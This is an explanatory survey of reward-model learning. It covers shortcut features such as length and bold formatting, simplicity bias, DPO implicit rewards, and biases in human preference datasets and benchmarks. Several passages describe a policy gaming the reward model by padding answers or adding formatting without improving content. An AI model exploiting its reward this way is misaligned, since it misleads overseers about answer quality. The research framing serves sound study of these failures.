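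If length were the only feature, its weight would settle at 2.2, where the pushes on length cancel and the model gives the longer answer a 90% chance of winning. On average the model now gives the labels a probability of 0.82, so the average strength of the push is 0.18 and the push on the intended feature has fallen to 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018. The shortcut has removed most of the errors that could have driven the model to learn the intended feature. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) discusses a related result called gradient starvation, in which the trained network responds less to one feature the stronger another is. It adds that the original work on gradient starvation did not explicitly show the pushes shrinking during training, though they do shrink in the length example.

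The table follows both weights when each training step adds the average push to each weight.

| Step | Length weight | Intended weight | Probability given to the label when the longer answer won | When the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 14 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
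| 5,000 | 1.2 | 32 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The model is close to its maximum reliance on length after 20 steps, but it takes about 1,000 to start ranking the exceptions correctly. The intended rule eventually outweighs length, because its weight keeps growing while the length weight levels off near 1.1. Ordinary training may stop long before this happens, since developers often make only one or two passes over the labels. The number of steps in a real run depends on the step size and the data, so the ratio of 1,000 to 20 is more informative than either number. Someone who checked overall accuracy at step 100 would see 90% and might reasonably conclude that training had finished.

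*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar result for networks whose internal features barely change during training. The network learns the shortcut faster at first if

β^s(2α − 1) > β^c

If α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and the two βs are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature, the length example gives 1 × 0.8 on the left and 0.1 on the right. On this reading, a network can learn a shortcut before the intended feature, even if the shortcut is right less often, if it represents the shortcut more strongly.

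### Rules that combine conditions

The intended feature in this example is a single measurement, so it is easier to learn than the preferences that cause most difficulty. Suppose labellers want a long answer to a request for advice and a short one to a factual question, and each kind of prompt makes up half the data. The average first push on length is then 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. The kind of prompt alone can't help either, because it is the same for both answers. The model needs to combine length with the kind of prompt, but the first step doesn't move it towards that combination unless the network already represents it.

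Theorists study rules of this kind as versions of XOR, the rule "exactly one of these two things is true". As its title states, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that SGD favours a shortcut in this setting. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, relate training time to a quantity they call the leap. Roughly, it is the largest number of new inputs that a network has to combine at once before it can make further progress. For inputs with d dimensions, they conjecture that training time grows as

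d^max(leap, 2)

and they prove a version for some functions and networks with two layers. A rule that depends on three features together, with no pattern in any one or two of them, has a leap of 3. A rule that brings in the same three features one at a time has a leap of 1. With 1,000 dimensions, the first would take about 1,000 times as long.

This gives some reason for optimism about human preferences, which usually have partial patterns. If longer answers win somewhat more often overall, a network can learn that first and then learn that factual questions are different. Learning the crude rule is a step towards learning the full one, although the two also compete. The theory assumes a network without pretraining and inputs in which no direction stands out, so its training times don't apply directly to reward models.

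### What pretraining makes simple

In the length example, the difference of 0.1 reflects how strongly the network represents the intended feature, and is not a property of the preference itself. If pretraining had made that representation stronger, so that the difference was 1, the first push on the feature would be 0.50, larger than the 0.40 on length. The model would then rank every pair correctly after one step instead of about 1,000. A stronger feature receives a larger push, and each unit of weight on it also changes the score by more, so a feature with a tenth of the strength starts to affect the score at a hundredth of the speed. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this for very wide networks, in which training divides into separate directions that each have their own speed.

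A rule that would take pages to write down can be easy to learn if the network already has a strong feature for it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of this idea by Burns and colleagues, who trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The strong model was better at recovering the right answers if they first trained it, without labels, on material related to the task. Harris and colleagues take this as evidence that prior training can make the intended concept the simpler fit, even when some of the labels are wrong.

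The way a reward model turns its internal representation into a score also affects which features are cheap. A language model can serve as its own reward model, without a separate scoring layer. Its score for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x))

where π is the probability that the model writes the answer, π_ref is the same probability before training on preferences, and β is a constant. Developers use this implicit reward when they train a language model directly on comparison labels, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, asked why it usually ranks new answers less accurately than an explicit reward model, one with a scoring layer, even when both start from the same network and learn from the same labels with the same loss.

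They worked out how one labelled pair changes the score of some other answer. If the network's internal representations h stay fixed, the change for an explicit reward model is

change in score = step size × (1 − P) × h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where P is the probability the model had given to the label, and the dot stands for a measure of overlap. The score of the new answer rises if the network represents it as more like the chosen answer than the rejected one. Two answers with the same meaning and different words can have similar representations, so a label on one of them carries over to the other. For an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which words the answers share. Making one word more probable leaves less probability for its alternatives, including synonyms, so training can lower the score of a paraphrase of the chosen answer.

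Razin and colleagues tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they labelled as chosen, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. When they paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had reversed the preference for the new wording.

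In a more realistic test, they trained both kinds on a general chat collection and a mathematics collection, starting from six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same collection | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | The same kind of pairs, paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
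| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same collection | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 51% | 52% |

The scoring layer helps most when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. But the implicit models did better when they moved from chat to mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. They ruled out one popular explanation for the implicit models' weakness, that such a model must learn to write good answers before it can recognise them. On a puzzle about finding routes through a network of points, implicit models identified the correct route in 99% of new pairs but could not write a single correct route.

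### Values that come from the base model

Pretraining also affects judgements that the labels barely cover. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They had each reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Among the ten highest-scoring entries, the Gemma group averaged five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama group averaged 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement.

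Before they were trained as reward models, the underlying language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words. To see how much preference training would change it, Christian and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Gemma model with identical settings on the same roughly 77,000 comparisons. The difference narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through the two passes over the data.

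Training on more comparisons reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the difference largely disappeared at roughly 100,000. That many pairs did not close the gap between either model and Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. A large gap also remained in two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although their method deliberately preserves much of the original language model and so may preserve its values too.

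A likely reason is that few of the comparisons depended on whether freedom matters more than friendship. Labels change a score only through features that distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones, so scores based on other features stay roughly where they started. Two reward models can fit the same labels and still rank values differently. But one-word answers are an unusual test, and the experiment doesn't measure how often such differences would change the ranking of two full answers to an ordinary request.

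### Whether the bias puts any preference out of reach

On one view, simplicity bias affects only the order in which a network learns rules and the amount of data it needs. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) give the clearest version of this view in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as trying to describe the labels in as few bits as possible, counting the bits needed to state the rule and to correct its mistakes. A complicated rule is then worth adopting only when there are enough labels that the bits it saves on corrections make up for the extra bits needed to state it.

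In the length example, a model that uses only length still needs 0.47 bits per label to record which answer won. If the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to state and makes no mistakes, it gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 labels. If the model already has a rule that is right in 999 pairs out of 1,000, and stating the one remaining kind of exception would again take 1,000 bits, the longer rule needs about 88,000 labels, because it saves only 0.011 bits per label. Rare exceptions therefore take more labels to learn than common ones, even when they are no harder to describe. Fewer labels are needed if pretraining has shortened the description. On a partly artificial benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features as this theory predicts. Their theory also predicts that more data can sometimes do harm, by leading networks to learn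 complicated cues that are unreliable elsewhere.

Shah and colleagues directly tested whether networks ignore complex features because they cannot learn them, and found that the networks could learn them. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the data, the same kinds of network learned the complex features from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy.

Some rules really are out of reach, but for reasons unrelated to their complexity. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* shows that a two-layer network cannot represent certain simple, slowly varying functions if its neurons lack an adjustable constant term. No amount of data would help, and adding the constant solves the problem. Reward models can have a similar defect. Suppose a developer freezes the pretrained network and trains only a linear scoring layer, and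 the frozen representation contains length and the kind of prompt as separate features with no combination of the two. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so its contribution cancels:

gap = w_L × (length of A − length of B) + w_P × (prompt − prompt) = w_L × (length of A − length of B)

Such a model must apply the same preference about length to every prompt. Training the whole network could create the missing combination.

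The claim that the bias affects only the order of learning and the amount of data needed also depends on the kind of data. In the length example, the intended feature agreed with every label, so its weight could grow without limit and eventually outweigh length. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study the implicit rewards used in DPO when the best-fitting weights are finite. They report that reliance on a shortcut can then persist even with unlimited comparisons from the same source. This happens if the shortcut predicts the winner directly, or if it is correlated with the intended features and so shares their predictive value.

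A small change to the length example produces the same result. Suppose the network reads the intended feature correctly in only 85% of pairs, length still agrees with the label in 90%, and the two err independently. With both differences scaled to plus or minus 1, the weights that best predict the labels are ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.7 for the intended feature and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 for length. Whenever the two disagree, the model chooses the answer that length favours, which matches the label 61% of the time. A million more labels from the same source would only make the estimates of those weights more precise. The model would still fail once a policy learned to pad its answers, because length would then no longer predict quality. To reduce the weight on length, developers would need a more accurate representation of the intended feature or comparisons in which longer answers win less often.

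## What human preference data contains

A reward model can learn a condition or exception in people's preferences only if some of the labels depend on that condition or exception. The length example assumed that such labels existed, because the intended feature agreed with every label. Real comparison data may contain far less evidence about what people want. In that case, no learner could recover the full preference, even with a suitable inductive bias.

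*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examines seven widely used datasets of human preferences. It distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its labelers expressed. A dataset can measure a preference only if the two answers in a pair differ in the relevant way. If both answers to every travel question recommend cheap hotels, the labels can't show whether people would prefer luxury ones.

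### Which features predict the labels

Movva and colleagues wanted to find the important differences between answers without deciding in advance what to look for. They ran both answers in each pair through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, to express each difference using about four features out of 32. For each feature, a language model wrote a short description, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature was strong. A second language model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the description only if the results correlated with the feature. About 20 of the 32 features passed. Finally, the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature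 changed an answer's chance of winning when length stayed the same.

The researchers compared these features with a three-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same collection, to see how much of the labelling the features account for. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a random pair in which the first answer was preferred above a random pair in which the second was preferred. Guessing would give 0.5.

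| Collection | Source of the comparisons | 32 features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to a website that compares chatbots | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | People in 38 countries, many discussing contested topics | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | People choosing among four answers from one model | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
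| Reddit | Votes on comments written by people | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | Labellers judging helpfulness and harmlessness for the AI company Anthropic | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average, the features recover 67% of the reward model's gain. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies a similar method to six collections and attributes much of the predictable signal to five to ten concepts.

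These figures measure the features against a reward model, which may itself miss the complex part of human preference, so they don't show that two-thirds of human preference is simple. A larger network doesn't seem to uncover much more. On Community Alignment, a reward model with eight billion parameters predicted 68.7% of new labels, against 68.6% for one with three billion. The remaining labels could reflect noise, differences of taste, or conditions that neither network learned. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, so the results apply only to more subjective conversations.

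A more direct test of complexity is whether the prompt changes which answer people prefer. Movva and colleagues trained a simple classifier on embeddings of the answers alone, and it scored 0.717 on average. Adding terms that let the effect of an answer's features depend on the prompt raised this to only 0.726. Seeing the prompt therefore adds little to what such a classifier can predict, although an answer often reveals what the user asked. HH-RLHF was an exception, where the score rose from 0.647 to 0.674. The full reward model scored 0.789 on HH-RLHF, so the labels in that collection contain a good deal that simple features miss.

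The descriptions of the features are less certain than the features' predictive power. Verhoeven and colleagues rebuilt the method with a different embedding model and struggled to reproduce the published features, many of which came out as near-duplicates. Movva and colleagues, however, had obtained closely matching features on HH-RLHF when they changed the embedding model or the random starting point. The predictions in the table use the features directly, so they do not depend on the descriptions being right.

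### Collections that contradict one another

A few preferences, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting, appear in every collection, but most do not. Movva and colleagues compared the collections by having a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes help an answer win on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favour a critical stance, which the labellers in Community Alignment dislike. LMArena users strongly prefer an informal tone, while in PRISM that tone has the largest negative effect of any feature tested.

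The datasets also conflict on safety. On LMArena, refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this effect is strongest, one answer properly refuses a toxic request and the other complies. In HH-RLHF, however, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers the chance of winning by 14 percentage points.

Developers often combine collections to get more labels. Suppose responses with jokes win 60% of comparisons in one collection and 40% in another of the same size. A reward model that cannot distinguish the collections does best by predicting 50% and giving jokes no weight, although neither group of labellers is indifferent to them. If the writing style reveals which collection a pair came from, the model can fit both groups by learning a separate rule for each. The exception it learns would then depend on the source of the data and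 might not apply to a new user.

Reversing a small number of labels can remove a conflict between preference data and the intended preference. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 of the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety part of a standard benchmark, where guessing would score 25%. A model trained on the reversed labels scored 46.2%, and its other results were about the same. The network could therefore represent a preference for refusing harmful requests, but the original labels had taught it the opposite.

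Labels can also suggest a preference that the labellers probably don't have. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the labellers place themselves at the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples, and the likely explanation is that sustainability was irrelevant to the question. The labellers may have meant "leave the environment out when it is irrelevant", but their labels also fit "always leave the environment out". To distinguish the two rules, the collection would need prompts where sustainability matters.

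### What reward models memorise

The 25 reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained on overlapping subsets also show which labels a model fits by memorising particular pairs. Their measure is counterfactual memorisation:

memorisation = (average probability given to the label by the 20 models trained on the pair) − (average probability given to it by the 5 other models)

If the first average is 0.95 and the second is 0.60, the pair scores 0.35. A score near zero can mean that the models predict the label well whether or not they were trained on the pair, or badly either way, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately. They always left out all of a user's pairs together, so that a model could not learn the user's taste from their other labels.

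The team applied the measure to PRISM and to the English part of Community Alignment. PRISM supplied about 57,900 pairs of answers from 1,400 users, who rated each answer from 1 to 100. In the first turn of each conversation, the answers came from a pool of 21 language models. In later turns, they came from whichever model the user had liked best. Community Alignment supplied about 137,000 pairs from about 770 users. Users picked the best of four answers written by the same model, so each choice gives three pairs, with the chosen answer paired with each of the other three.

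The researchers then tested which properties of a pair predicted its scores, using information about users and models along with 84 automatically measured features. The models memorised easy pairs in both collections, where strength of preference was among the best predictors. They did much better on clear-cut pairs than on less clear ones when they had trained on them, but only slightly better when they had not. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that an ideal reward model would instead use general rules for the obvious cases and memorise the difficult ones.

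Part of this result for PRISM may come from the training method, because the loss included an extra term for how much higher the user had rated the chosen answer. The pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term. But Community Alignment users gave no ratings, so the researchers had to estimate the strength of preference from prompts that several users had answered.

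In PRISM, the identity of the language model that wrote each answer mattered even more than strength of preference. The reward models' input did not identify which model had written an answer, but they could recognise the model's style. They favoured answers from models that users generally liked, and on unseen pairs they did badly whenever an answer from a less popular model won. They could fit such pairs in training only by memorising them. Knowing which model usually writes better answers helps predict labels in PRISM, but it doesn't explain why a particular answer was better.

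In Community Alignment, the reward models had no differences between models to exploit, but they did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users' English and topics were not noticeably different from those of other users. Nearly all of them came from a second wave of recruitment aimed at including more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised features of that wave. Because education and recruitment wave almost coincide, it is also possible that less educated users simply wanted different answers.

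The models' reliance on length and compliance helps to explain which other cases they memorised. They correctly predicted new cases in which the longer or more compliant answer won, but mostly had to memorise the rest. In PRISM, the pairs with the most memorisation often had a very short chosen answer, sometimes a single word. The models also had to memorise refusals. Whether a short answer or a refusal is better depends on the request, so a model that memorises these cases has fitted the exceptions without learning when they apply.

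In about 1.2% of PRISM's pairs, or roughly 700, only one of the two answers was in English. The models predicted the labels on these pairs about as well as other labels if they had trained on them, but much worse if they had not. Several hundred examples were evidently too few for this network to learn when a user wants an answer in another language.

These experiments have several limits. The researchers repeated them with a larger network only on PRISM, using three billion parameters instead of one billion, with eight training runs and two held-out runs per pair. The agreement with the main results therefore shows little about networks with more than ten billion parameters. The researchers trained for three passes to study memorisation, but accuracy on new pairs was highest after one, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment. Developers who stop after one pass should see less memorisation.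 The feature analysis can identify associations but not what the networks compute internally.

### Pairs that a trained model still gets wrong

A reward model can still rank some pairs contrary to their labels after training on them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) studied a 435-million-parameter reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant that had trained on data including HH-RLHF. The model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs, or about 42,000. An earlier version that had not trained on HH-RLHF did so in 43%. Training had corrected the ranking in 26% of pairs and reversed a correct ranking in another 8%.

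Revel and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo mark whether each answer was helpful and whether it was harmless. In 73% of pairs, the marks did not distinguish the two answers. In the rest, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those the reward model had ranked wrongly both times.

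Revel and colleagues take this as evidence that many of the resistant labels are noisy or ambiguous. That is plausible, and some may be mistakes. But yes-or-no marks are crude and can miss large differences in quality between two harmless and helpful answers. The same pattern would also appear if both models missed an exception, because they would agree with each other and disagree with the labeller. The 26% therefore includes both labels that a reward model should ignore and labels that it most needs to learn from.

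### How collection favours simple cues

How the answers are produced determines much of what labels can teach. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. Movva and colleagues found that the answers in PRISM, which came from 21 models, differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. Answers in Community Alignment differed more in content and less in style, because the developers prompted one model to write four answers expressing diverse values. If one answer in a pair refuses and the other is detailed, the label doesn't show how the person would choose between two detailed answers that differ in one important condition.

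In many pairs, the two answers differ obviously in formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted formats in the preferred and rejected answers of several collections. Among about 50,000 human comparisons from the site now called LMArena, 39% of preferred answers contained a list, compared with 32% of rejected ones. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones. In a collection judged by GPT-4, the figures for bold text were 43% and 17%.

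A slight tendency in the labels can become a consistent bias in the reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested a model trained on 700,000 mixed comparisons in which 2.4% of preferred answers and 1.7% of rejected ones contained bold text. If the formats of the two answers are independent, the bold answer won only about 58% of the pairs in which just one was bold. Yet when given 200 pairs that were identical except for bold text, the model preferred the bold version in 95.5%. This figure measures the bias's consistency, not its size, since any difference in score counts as a win. In the Bradley–Terry model, a score advantage of 0.33 gives a 58% chance of winning, and a reward model with that advantage for bold text would choose it every time if nothing else differed. A policy can gain this advantage in every answer by adding bold text, without improving the content.

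A reward model can also learn a simple bias from very few labels. Zhang and colleagues started with at most 71,600 pairs, removed examples containing a given format (bold text or lists), and added pairs that were identical except that the preferred answer used the format. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the format in otherwise identical pairs.

| Added pairs, relative to the starting collection | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
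|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists, and about 500 were enough to create a strong one for bold text. These conditions were unusually favourable, because each added pair isolated the format and no other pair contradicted it. Labels about an exception rarely isolate it, and other pairs usually contradict them.

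Formatting probably influences people's choices more when their instructions are vague. If they only have to say which answer is better, they can judge quality by general appearance. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in the UltraFeedback dataset, whose labels come from separate scores for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They suggest that the named criteria may be the reason. But GPT-4 gave those scores, so the comparison doesn't show how people would respond to the same criteria. The bias toward lists was also only slightly weaker, with preferred answers containing them 6.6 points more often than rejected ones, compared with 7.2 points in the human comparisons. For bold text, the difference in UltraFeedback was only 0.5 points.

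Time pressure could have a similar effect. A labeller can see a list at a glance but may need several minutes to check a medical claim. None of these studies timed the labellers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Unusually, part of the Community Alignment dataset includes labellers' short written explanations of their choices. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the four features most active in each pair, and 60% matched at least one, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The other 40% may include reasons that the features missed, though the explanations were often brief and people describe their own reasons imperfectly. An explanation such as "this had nothing to do with my question" would resolve the ambiguity about sustainability, but a standard reward model trains only on the choice.

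### How often a rare exception appears

Suppose a developer collects 50,000 comparisons, and one prompt in 1,000 falls under a particular exception, such as the warning needed when someone asks about two medicines that are dangerous together. The table shows how many of these prompts remain at each stage. It assumes that only one pair in ten includes the warning in just one of its two answers, and that labellers choose that answer 80% of the time.

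| Type of pair | Expected number in 50,000 |
|---|---|
| The exception applies to the prompt | 50 |
| Only one of the two answers contains the warning | 5 |
| The labeller chooses the answer with the warning | 4 |

So fifty relevant prompts provide about four labels that support the exception and one that contradicts it. In the other 45 pairs, both answers contain the warning or neither does, so the label depends on something else. If training makes a single pass in batches of 128, at most about five of its 391 steps will include a pair in which only one answer contains the warning.

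An ordinary test would be unlikely to reveal the problem. A reward model that got all five pairs wrong would lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If the developer set aside 2,500 of the comparisons for testing, there would be a 78% chance that none of them tested the exception. A complex preference may have many such exceptions. On the same assumptions, a hundred of them would together cover a tenth of all prompts but affect the label in only 1% of pairs.

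The compression estimate in the previous section was about 88,000 labels for an exception that affects one pair in 1,000. Here the exception changes which choice is better in only one pair in 10,000, so learning it would take about 680,000 labels even without labelling mistakes, unless pretraining has made the exception easier to describe.

Zhang and colleagues used about 500 pairs to teach a strong preference for bold text, a far simpler rule. The developer would need around five million comparisons to get 500 informative pairs about the medicines by sampling prompts at random.

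## How well reward models judge fine distinctions and differing tastes

An ordinary test set contains so few rare exceptions that a reward model can get them all wrong and still score well. Researchers therefore build benchmarks around important distinctions. *RewardBench* (2024) set the usual format of a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. The model passes if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing is right 50% of the time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly to 25%.

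Accuracy on pairs is hard to compare directly with accuracy on sets of four. In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that beats each of three rivals 90% of the time has nine times the strength of each, so it comes first among the four 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, of the time. The best models on the original RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, and on this estimate the change from pairs to sets of four alone could account for about 15 of those points.

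A person's score on a reward model test depends on where the right answers come from. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so a reward model that scores 73% on a test made from one labeller's choices does as well as another labeller would. Malik and colleagues avoided this limit by using answers they could check for correctness. A careful person with enough time should score close to 100% on such a test.

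### Scores when the right answer is known

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. The table compares a trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that Malik and colleagues prompted to judge the answers.

| Domain | What the right answer does | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Avoids factual errors | 84.6% | 75.5% |
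| Precise instructions | Obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Mathematics | Reaches the correct result | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | Complies or refuses as the request requires | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Focus | Stays on the user's question | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Ties | Is one of several equally correct answers | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| Average | | 84.1% | 79.5% |

The precise-instructions domain comes closest to testing a conditional preference, because one clause in the prompt can make an otherwise good answer wrong. Skywork chose the wrong answer for a third of these prompts, even though a short program can check whether an answer obeys the constraint. Its near-perfect score for focus shows that it can tell whether an answer is on topic.

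The leading scores have risen little since then. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* reported 85.0% on RewardBench 2 for a system in which a language model follows an evaluation procedure to judge answers. Skywork still scored 84.1% in the same comparison. Replacing the 27-billion-parameter judge with a 122-billion-parameter one lowered the system's score to 82.9%.

### Style against substance

In most tests, a reward model can recognise good answers by their style, because stronger language models usually write answers that are both more accurate and better presented. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removes this clue by having the same language model write both the right and the wrong answer. In one example, the correct answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong one changes "superposition" to "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct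 answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave 4.66 to a longer answer with the same mistake.

Liu and colleagues prepared each right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Matching every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine pairs. Both answers have the same style in the three Normal pairs. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three Easy pairs, and the wrong answer has it in the three Hard pairs. A reward model that judged only substance would score about the same on all three groups of pairs.

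The table combines results from RM-Bench with a later comparison in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 74.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 82.6% |

The 2024 model had the highest average score of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, but it did worse than guessing on Hard pairs, in which the right answer is plain and the wrong one is elaborate. It chose the right answer in 28.4% of Hard pairs in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

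By a rough calculation, the 8B model from 2025 is much better at detecting errors than the 2024 model, but style still has more than two-thirds of its earlier effect. The calculation uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which measure how strongly a model favours the right answers. Between the two models, the log-odds on Normal pairs rose from 1.08 to 1.79. The effect of style, measured as half the difference in log-odds between Easy and Hard pairs, fell from 1.11 to 0.79. Within the 2025 series, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters added 15 points on Hard and less than two on Easy, as one would expect if larger pretrained networks represent substance better.

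The best RM-Bench average is now higher still, with *Skill-RM* reporting 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 91.5% for its own system. Since the average weights the three levels equally, the Skywork model must have scored at least 78.4% on Hard pairs, even if it made no mistakes on Easy and Normal ones. The claim that reward models do no better than chance when style opposes substance was true of the best models in 2024 but is now out of date.

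The same reward model can score differently in different publications, so comparing scores between them requires some caution. InternLM2-20B scored 50.7% on Hard in RM-Bench and 62.8% in the later comparison, while Nemotron-340B scored 56.1% in both. A model's average score can also change little when what it relies on changes. In *Patterning in Practice*, changing the training of a nine-billion-parameter model raised its Hard score from 42.4% to 52.6% and lowered its Easy score from 87.6% to 82.0%, but its average rose by only 1.7 points.

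Reward models make some of their mistakes on Hard pairs because their reaction to formatting outweighs what they have already learned about substance. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of reward models on 500 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that responded most consistently to the formatting, most of which were in the early layers. They then set ten of these features to zero whenever the model scored an answer. This raised accuracy on Hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, without further training.

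### Safety, morality and social bias

Social judgements often depend on context that no computer program can check. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Misaligned by Reward*, turned existing tests of safety, morality, ethical reasoning and social bias into pairs of answers. The first version, from May 2026, tested five reward models and two chat models. The best scores were 70.5% on safety, 69.6% on morality and 66.5% on ethics. The current version, titled *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, covers 27 stronger models and examines five leading ones in detail. These five scored 84–92% on safety, 88–95% on morality and 70–75% on ethics. The poor results in the first version therefore reflect the models it tested more than reward models in general.

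The morality test gives the best evidence on whether reward models can apply unstated conditions. Each story describes a situation, a person's intention and two courses of action, one of which breaks a social norm. Ghazaryan and Dönmez left out the sentence stating the norm, so the reward model had to infer it. Leading models scored around 90%, which means they can do this for common norms. The researchers traced some of the near-chance results on ethical reasoning to the format of the prompts, so the test may account for part of the remaining weakness.

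A reward model can score very low even when it can tell the answers apart. In the first version of the paper, a reward model called Beaver chose the safe answer in only 14.2% of the safety pairs, while random choice would have scored about 50%. Beaver distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones fairly well but ranked them in the wrong order. The labels or the training objective are a more likely cause of this kind of error than the network's capacity.

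The bias tests have no correct answers in the same sense. One of them, StereoSet, offers two sensible continuations of a sentence, one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical. The Skywork model chose the stereotypical one in only 51% of all pairs because opposing biases nearly cancelled out. It chose the stereotype in 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about professions, and the anti-stereotype in 57% of the pairs about race and 60% of those about religion. The figure for religion is based on only 78 pairs, so it is less certain than the split between gender and race. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the reverse.

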